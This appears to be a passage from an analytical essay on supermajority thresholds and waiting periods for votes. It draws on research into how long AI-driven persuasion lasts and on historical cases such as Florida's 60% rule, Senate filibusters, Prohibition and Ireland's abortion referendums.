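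Real campaigns also have opponents. In these experiments, each person heard from one AI system on a given question and did not later hear the other side's reply. If two campaigns are equally persuasive and reach equally many voters, their effects roughly cancel out. A proposal that would have won 54% without them still wins about 54%, and a 60% rule defeats it even though persuasion gave it no advantage. If the Yes campaign reaches 60% of voters and the No campaign reaches 30%, Yes gains about 3 points, compared with 6 if there were no No campaign. The net gain depends mostly on the difference in reach, which depends on money and access to voters as well as on the quality of the AI system.

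### How long the effects last

Political persuasion fades considerably within a month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted participants from their first experiment and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues followed up only their American election experiment, more than a month later. People who had changed their view of the candidates had kept about 34% of the change. When the researchers compared the group that had heard the case for Harris with the group that had heard the case for Trump, 26% of the original gap remained, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Nobody followed up the psychedelics experiment, so it isn't known whether its much larger effects lasted.

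The moral effects seem to fade more slowly than the political ones. Lyu and colleagues found 72% to 81% of the shift still in place after two weeks, but the political experiments followed people for longer. If the same proportion faded every two weeks, 52% to 66% would remain after four, still more than in those experiments. The difference could come from the subject or from the method. Lyu and colleagues' participants worked through 20 dilemmas with a chatbot and then judged the same dilemmas again, while the political conversations took only a few minutes. Teng and colleagues' conversations were equally short, but regression to the mean makes their follow-up a poor measure of fading.

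These figures matter for a waiting period between two votes, which works best against persuasion that wears off. Suppose that 48% of voters would support the law on digital minds without a campaign, and that AI conversations raise this to 54% on the day of the first vote. A second vote will stop the law only if no more than a third of that 6-point gain is left. The result a month later would depend on which estimate is right:

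| Share of the gain left | Support at the second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 49.6% | fails |
| 36% | 50.2% | passes |
| 42% | 50.5% | passes |
| 72% | 52.3% | passes |

A month is therefore too short to rely on, especially if shifts in moral views fade more slowly than shifts in political ones. A year seems safer, but that assumes the fading continues, and none of these researchers followed people for close to a year.

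A longer wait also gives the campaign time to return, and AI makes it cheap to repeat the same conversations. If the campaign can do so just before the second vote, support may go back to 54%. The effect has no time to fade if voters fill in a postal ballot straight after a conversation. So the better reason for waiting is that it gives opponents time to find mistakes and answer them. None of these experiments tested how persuasive an AI-written moral argument remains after people hear a good reply.

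However, a waiting period doesn't correct for temporary persuasion against a law if only winning proposals get a second vote. Suppose a No campaign cuts support from 52% to 49% under simple majority rule, and the proposal fails. Support may be back at 51% a month later, but there is no second vote. For a waiting period to treat both sides alike, supporters of a narrowly defeated proposal would need the right to bring it back after the same interval.

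## Whom high bars have protected

A high bar should prevent some mistaken adoptions but also lead to some mistaken rejections. Past votes show which proposals high bars stopped, which they let through and who gained. But nobody can call a result a mistake without judging whether the proposal was better than the existing law. Almost everyone now condemns lynching, but people still disagree about abortion, so one person may count a vote on abortion as a success for the rule and another as a failure.

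### Majorities that lost in Florida

Florida adopted its 60% rule for constitutional amendments in 2006. From then through 2024, 13 amendments won more than half the vote but failed, according to Ballotpedia's *List of state ballot measures that failed supermajority requirements*. Two more did so in November 2026: a larger state reserve fund, which won 59.3% (Venkatasubban, *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote*, 2026), and a tax exemption for farm equipment (Kelley, *Floridians put Amendment 2 out to pasture, defeat Amendment 1*, 2026). Of these 15, the table lists all five that citizens proposed by petition and four of the ten that the legislature proposed.

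| Year | Proposed amendment | Yes vote | Source of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | End public funding of election campaigns | 52.5% | Legislature |
| 2014 | Legalise medical marijuana | 57.6% | Petition |
| 2016 | Solar energy rights, with limits on subsidies | 50.8% | Petition |
| 2020 | Open primary elections | 57.0% | Petition |
| 2022 | Tax relief for some public workers | 58.7% | Legislature |
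| 2024 | Legalise marijuana for adults | 55.9% | Petition |
| 2024 | A right to abortion | 57.2% | Petition |
| 2024 | End public funding of election campaigns | 50.4% | Legislature |
| 2026 | A larger reserve fund | 59.3% | Legislature |

The abortion amendment would have created a right to abortion before a fetus is viable, or later to protect the patient's health. It won by 6,070,758 votes to 4,548,379 but fell about 300,000 short of 60%, so the state's ban on most abortions after six weeks stayed in force. The vote totals don't show whether that outcome was right. People who think women have a right to decide will call it a mistaken rejection, while people who think a fetus has a right to live will say the 60% bar prevented a mistaken adoption and protected beings who can't vote.

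The bar only delayed medical marijuana. Its supporters tried again in 2016 and won about 71% of the vote. If the change was an improvement, the delay harmed patients, who went two more years without legal treatment. They might still be without it if support had stayed at 58%.

The solar amendment is Florida's best example of a high bar stopping a misleading campaign. The state's big electric utilities paid for most of the campaign. The amendment offered Floridians a right to own or lease solar equipment, which they could already do. It would also have given constitutional protection to rules that stop other customers from subsidising solar owners. In a recording that emerged before the vote, an official at a conservative think tank called the tactic "political jiu-jitsu". The amendment would have passed under simple majority rule.

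The bar has stopped Florida's lawmakers more often than its citizens, since most of the failed amendments came from the legislature. It twice blocked legislators' attempts to end public campaign financing. But it probably hurts citizens more, because they can propose only constitutional amendments by petition, while legislators can pass ordinary laws whenever they have the votes.

Ballotpedia counts 30 measures in eight states that failed between 2000 and 2024 despite winning more Yes than No votes. Few were about morality. Apart from Florida's votes on abortion and marijuana, they mostly concerned taxes, courts and how government operates. For example, a 2024 proposal to raise judges' retirement age in New Hampshire, which requires two thirds of the vote, failed with 65.6%.

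### Equal rights and civil rights

The US Constitution sets a much higher bar. Congress usually proposes an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it. The Equal Rights Amendment would have prohibited the federal government and the states from denying equal rights on account of sex. It passed the House of Representatives by 354 to 24 in October 1971 and the Senate by 84 to 8 in March 1972. By 1977, 35 states had ratified it, three short of the 38 it needed, and no others ratified it before the final deadline in June 1982.

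Polls usually found that most Americans supported the Equal Rights Amendment, but its opponents could block it by holding only 13 states, which made their work much easier. Their skilled campaign, led by the activist Phyllis Schlafly, argued among other things that the amendment would expose women to the military draft. In Illinois, majorities of legislators voted to ratify but fell short of the three fifths that the state required.

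Schwartzberg told Bullock and Long that the Equal Rights Amendment would have been very beneficial, but she is also sure that supermajority rules have blocked amendments she would have hated. Those who agree with her about equal rights have to count the amendment's defeat as a mistake, though perhaps a less harmful one than it seems. In 1971, the Supreme Court began to read much of the same protection into the Fourteenth Amendment, so women gained many of these rights through the courts.

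The clearest mistaken rejections happened in the Senate, where a minority can filibuster, preventing a vote by refusing to end debate. From 1917, ending debate required two thirds of the senators voting, except from 1949 to 1959, when it required two thirds of all senators. Since 1975 it has usually required three fifths of all senators.

In January 1922, the House passed a bill to make lynching a federal crime, by 231 votes to 119. Southern senators blocked it with a filibuster that December. The House passed similar bills in 1937 and 1940, and neither became law. The evidence that a majority of senators wanted these bills is weaker than people often assume. In 1938, two attempts to end debate on an anti-lynching bill failed by 37 to 51 and 42 to 46, so neither won even a simple majority, although some senators who voted to continue the debate may have supported the bill.

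The filibuster blocked fair employment bills even when most voting senators wanted to end debate. In February 1946, they voted 48 to 36 to end debate on one such bill, which fell short of the required supermajority. In July 1950, they voted 55 to 33, which would have met a 60% rule based on votes cast. But the Senate at the time required 64 of its 96 members, so absent senators counted against the bill. Congress outlawed most job discrimination by race in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, after the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end a filibuster of 60 working days. Congress didn't make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

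Hardly anyone now thinks that the laws these filibusters preserved were better than the bills they stopped. The people harmed were mostly Black southerners, and southern states had kept most of them from voting. The senators in the blocking minority were therefore chosen by electorates that excluded most of the people they harmed.

### Prohibition

Prohibition, the Eighteenth Amendment's ban on making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, passed one of the highest bars in any democracy. In December 1917 the House approved the amendment by 282 to 128 and the Senate by 47 to 8. Three quarters of the states had ratified it by January 1919, and 46 of the 48 eventually did. The ban took effect in January 1920, and the country repealed it in December 1933.

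Most people now think adopting Prohibition was a mistake, though drinking and deaths from liver disease fell in its early years. It won easily partly because the Anti-Saloon League, the main campaign group, asked its followers to vote for any candidate who opposed alcohol, whatever their party. In a close race, a few per cent of voters who cared about nothing else could decide the result, so legislators had good reason to support Prohibition even where most of their constituents were lukewarm about it. The First World War also helped, because many brewers were German American and the government wanted to save grain.

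Ohio's legislature ratified the Prohibition amendment in January 1919, but that November Ohioans voted to overturn the decision by a margin of 479 votes out of about a million. The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that their vote had no legal effect, because the Constitution leaves ratification to legislatures. States whose legislators feared the Anti-Saloon League therefore counted toward the three-quarters requirement whether or not the League had convinced their voters, so meeting it was weak evidence that the arguments for Prohibition were good.

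Repeal faced the same bar, and 13 states could have kept the ban in force. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who had helped to write the amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Then the Depression made the jobs and taxes from legal alcohol more attractive. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933 and sent it to specially elected state conventions instead of legislatures. Nearly three quarters of voters chose delegates who favoured repeal, and the process took less than ten months.

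The United States repealed Prohibition after fourteen years, which is quick for an entrenched norm, but repeal needed an economic disaster and an enormous majority. Nobody knows when support for repeal first passed 50%, because the country never held a national vote. Legislators also weakened the ban without amending the Constitution. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and in spring 1933 Congress legalised weak beer by an ordinary statute. So a high bar for repeal may leave a norm on paper after officials have stopped enforcing it. Weak enforcement benefited drinkers, but it would put digital minds at risk, because their owners could delete them once nobody was checking.

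### Two votes on abortion in Ireland

In September 1983, Irish voters added a clause to their constitution that protected the right to life of the unborn. In May 2018, they removed it to let parliament legalise abortion. Parliament has to propose such amendments, but a simple majority of voters then decides.

| Vote | Yes | No | Yes share | Under a 60% rule | Under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
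| 1983, to add the clause | 841,233 | 416,136 | 66.9% | passes | passes |
| 2018, to repeal it | 1,429,981 | 723,632 | 66.4% | passes | fails |

Opponents of abortion will probably think that voters made a mistake in 2018, and supporters of access will probably think that they made one in 1983. A 60% rule would not have prevented either result. A two-thirds rule shows the danger of letting an earlier majority set the threshold for later ones. It would have let the ban through by about 3,000 votes and then blocked its repeal by about 5,800, even though almost the same share of voters wanted each change.

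The clause lasted 35 years under simple majority rule, so Ireland's law didn't swing back and forth. One reason is that citizens couldn't force a vote on it. A government had to be willing to hold one, and in 2016 the government first asked an assembly of 99 citizens to study the question over several weekends. Ireland therefore fits the slowed-majority view better than a country where any campaign with enough signatures can demand a referendum. But opinion on abortion also changes slowly, and a single country can't show how much the procedure contributed.

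### Powerful minorities and vulnerable ones

Critics such as the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that high bars mainly protect people who already have power. In *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025), they cite Schwartzberg's observation that those who gained from limits on majorities have often been powerful, such as slaveholders and later the defenders of Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South. They find this unsurprising because many of these limits were introduced when a ruling elite was giving up power and wanted protection from voters. In Chile, for example, the outgoing dictatorship left appointed senators and a guaranteed minimum of military spending.

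The requirement that three quarters of the states ratify a constitutional amendment protected slaveholders. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery. If all 15 had opposed an amendment to abolish it, 45 other states would have had to ratify. Even in June 1864, with most of the slave states' representatives gone from Congress because of the Civil War, the House voted for abolition by only 93 to 65, short of the required two thirds. The House passed the amendment in January 1865 by 119 to 56.

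Some of Levitsky and Ziblatt's evidence concerns institutions that can defeat a majority without a supermajority rule, such as Thailand's unelected senators and the US Electoral College. They would still require something like a two-thirds vote, or the approval of two successive parliaments, to change basic liberties and the rules of democracy, but would leave ordinary laws to simple majorities. On their view, a 60% rule for new moral norms would be right only where a norm threatened one of those liberties.

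The political scientist Barry Weingast offers a reason to protect even the powerful, who may overthrow majority rule if they expect to lose everything under it. He thinks Chile's landowners did this when they backed the 1973 coup. Levitsky and Ziblatt answer that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden are among the world's most majoritarian democracies and also among the most stable. But these countries are rich and have strong welfare states and independent courts, so their stability may owe little to their voting rules. Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves list several such conditions that make losing an election less frightening.

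A high bar has sometimes protected a vulnerable minority. In 2004 and 2006, the US House of Representatives voted on a constitutional amendment to define marriage throughout the country as the union of a man and a woman. Majorities supported it both times, by 227 to 186 and then 236 to 187, but neither reached the required two thirds. Gay Americans were far too few to block the amendment alone. They depended on representatives elected mostly by other people, and under the two-thirds rule they needed the votes of about a third of the House, instead of half, to stop it.

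South Africa is a harder test, because its government was determined to win. The country's founding constitution of 1909 required a two-thirds vote of both houses, sitting together, to remove voters in the Cape Province from the common electoral roll because of their race. In 1936, parliament removed Black Africans by 169 votes to 11, so the bar did not protect them. In 1951, the apartheid government tried to remove the voters it classed as Coloured, mostly people of mixed ancestry, by simple majority. The courts struck the law down because it had not passed with two thirds. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled it with supporters and got its two thirds in 1956, so the bar delayed the removal of Coloured voters by about five years.

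Hungary's two-thirds bar had a similar weakness. In 2010 the Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and two thirds of the seats in parliament. Levitsky and Ziblatt describe how it used that majority to impose a new constitution, pack the constitutional court and redraw electoral districts. A two-thirds bar in parliament protects much less than it seems to if the electoral system can turn about half the votes into two thirds of the seats.

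In 2006, Florida adopted a 60% threshold for constitutional amendments. This did not stop voters from banning same-sex marriage in 2008, with 61.9% of the vote. Federal courts have since made the ban unenforceable, but removing it from the constitution would also take 60%. In 2018, 64.5% of voters approved restoring voting rights to most people who had completed felony sentences. According to Ballotpedia, Colorado requires 55% to add text to its constitution but a simple majority for amendments that only delete text. Coloradans removed their own ban on same-sex marriage under the simple-majority rule in 2024, though their vote of about 64% would have met Florida's threshold too.

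In these cases, high bars helped people who already had a legal right to lose, such as the vote in the Cape or marriage in Massachusetts. The bar hurt Black southerners in 1946, who were asking for a protection they didn't yet have. The vulnerable group in the referendum on digital minds would also be seeking a new protection, so a high bar could hurt them. If the law passed and a later campaign tried to repeal it, a high bar could help them keep it.

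### The 2026 contest over the rules

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 43, a two-thirds rule for some local taxes. Voters in four other American states that year also rejected proposals from Republican-led legislatures to require more support for some ballot measures to pass.

| State | Proposed requirement | Sponsor or leading advocate | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | A majority in each of eight congressional districts, for citizens' amendments | Representative Ed Lewis | 19.7% |
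| North Dakota | 60% for all constitutional amendments | House Speaker Robin Weisz | about 44% |
| South Dakota | 60% for all constitutional amendments | Representative John Hughes | 42.4% |
| Utah | 60% for citizens' initiatives that raise taxes | Senator Lincoln Fillmore | about 38% in early returns |

Supporters mostly argued that constitutions should be stable and that outside money could change them too easily. In NPR's *Some states will ask voters to make it harder to pass constitutional* (2026), Weisz complained that people were cluttering North Dakota's constitution with trivial matters, and said the constitution should protect minorities from a simple majority. Hughes thought South Dakotans didn't understand the difference between amending the constitution and passing an ordinary law. A voter in Wetsch's *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass* (2026) said the constitution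 shouldn't change "at the drop of a hat".

Opponents said legislators were trying to use the measures to stop voters from overruling them. One opponent told South Dakota's legislators that voters had passed only 15 of 37 proposed amendments since 2002, which did not suggest a constitution out of control. In North Dakota, critics warned that just over 40% of voters could block an amendment, according to KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota's constitution* (2026). The measure might have had little effect there, since most recent amendments had won more than 60% of the vote. But some opponents of abortion backed it because they hoped it would block a future abortion-rights amendment. In June, North Dakotans had approved a different restriction, which limits each future amendment to a single subject.

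Missouri's proposal went furthest. KCUR (2026) calculated that about 156,000 voters in a single district, or 5.3% of the statewide vote, could have defeated an amendment that everyone else supported. The rule would have applied only to citizens' proposals, not to the legislature's. Ballotpedia's *Under proposed supermajority rule, every Missouri ballot initiative since 2020* (2025) found that voters in one conservative district had rejected all four citizens' amendments that the state had recently adopted, on Medicaid, marijuana, sports betting and abortion. Under the proposed rule, all four would have failed. Voters rejected the proposal, with 19.7% in favour (Winger, 2026, *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*).

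The groups that took sides in Missouri fit the charge about incumbents fairly well. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HJR 3*, a summary of the measure and the hearing on it, records support from the state Chamber of Commerce, the restaurant association, the Farm Bureau and groups opposed to abortion. Unions, the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and Planned Parenthood opposed it, but so did the estate agents' association, an established interest. Supporters also wanted to make sure that every part of the state had a say, a reason that didn't depend on protecting business.

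Utah's legislative leaders said they wanted to protect rural voters, a minority that city voters could outvote. Many rural voters apparently didn't want the protection. Schott reported in *4 in 10 Utah Republicans voted against Amendment B* (2026) that about 190,000 Republicans voted No, and that Republicans supplied more than two thirds of the No vote in eight rural counties. South Dakotans also rejected a higher bar, for the third time in eight years. Fifteen mostly small counties supported it, but they cast less than 7% of the state's votes, according to Dakota Free Press' *Republicans Get More Backing for Amendment L/60% Threshold in Smaller Counties* (2026), a post on a blog that opposed the measure.

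Utah's campaign is also a striking case of persuasion. In early September, a poll cited in Gehrke's *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state* (2026) found 50% of voters in favour of the amendment and 21% against. By late October, the same firm found 34% in favour and 56% against. Opponents had meanwhile campaigned with $1.7 million from the Fairness Project, a Washington group that backs progressive ballot measures, while the two main groups supporting the amendment spent about $120,000. The shift was far larger than the change in voting intentions that researchers measured after AI conversations in national elections, perhaps because few Utahns had thought about voting thresholds before.

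People who fear persuasion can read this in two ways. Weisz blamed a similar defeat in North Dakota on "deceptive and confusing" advertisements, and both sides there had spent more than $1.5 million. If he was right, expensive campaigns can defeat a rule meant to guard against them. Utahns may instead have learned what the measure would do. Gehrke notes that they had passed only seven initiatives since 1900 and that only two won more than 60%. The polls show how far opinion moved, but not whether the arguments that moved it were sound.

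Missourians did accept one high bar in November 2026, when they approved a measure that makes it harder for legislators to change laws that citizens have passed (Kellogg, 2026, *Missourians approve Amendment 6*). The official wording, in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Measures*, requires 80% of each chamber to send such a change to the voters, who then decide. Citizens can still propose and pass changes themselves with a simple majority, so the measure could suit someone who distrusts legislators more than they distrust advertising.

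Voters have sometimes accepted a higher bar for themselves. They passed four of the 11 measures on supermajority requirements put to them between 2000 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Five states certify measures on vote thresholds for ballot initiatives and amendments*.

### Proposals that nobody made

All these cases come from proposals that reached a vote. Schwartzberg pointed out to Bullock and Long that legislation with no hope of a supermajority never comes to the floor. She thinks this has probably kept out plenty of bad laws as well as good ones. Petition campaigns may also stop before a vote. Collecting signatures is expensive, so a group whose proposal polls at 54% in Florida may save its money or write something milder.

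We can't work out a bar's effects by counting near misses, because sponsors may abandon proposals that poll below the bar. Suppose that Floridians would have given 40 proposals between 50% and 60% of the vote since 2006, but sponsors abandoned 25 of them after seeing the polls. We would count 15 failures, the same number as if there had only ever been 15 such proposals. Whether the bar did more good than harm depends partly on how many of the 25 abandoned proposals were bad, and we can't check that because nobody has a list of them.

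Historians' selective memory adds a further bias. People remember the anti-lynching bills because they came to matter, but a foolish bill that died in 1922 is forgotten and rarely comes up in arguments about the filibuster. A count based on famous cases will therefore probably overstate how often rejections were mistaken.

Evidence is also missing on what would have happened under simple majority rule, though Ohio and Florida come close to providing a comparison. In August 2023, Ohio's voters rejected a proposal to raise the threshold for constitutional amendments to 60%, and that November they passed an abortion-rights amendment with 56.8% of the vote. A year later, an abortion-rights amendment in Florida won 57.2% but failed because the state requires 60%.

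But campaigns plan for the rule they face. Florida's opponents needed only just over 40% of the vote, while Ohio's needed half, so the two campaigns may have chosen different messages and spent different amounts. Florida's result might not have been 57.2% under simple majority rule.

The comparison is even harder for older cases. Without the filibuster, the Senate might have passed a fair employment law in 1946. Republicans won control of Congress that November and could have kept, weakened or repealed the law. Southern senators might also have stopped it from passing by trading their votes on other bills.
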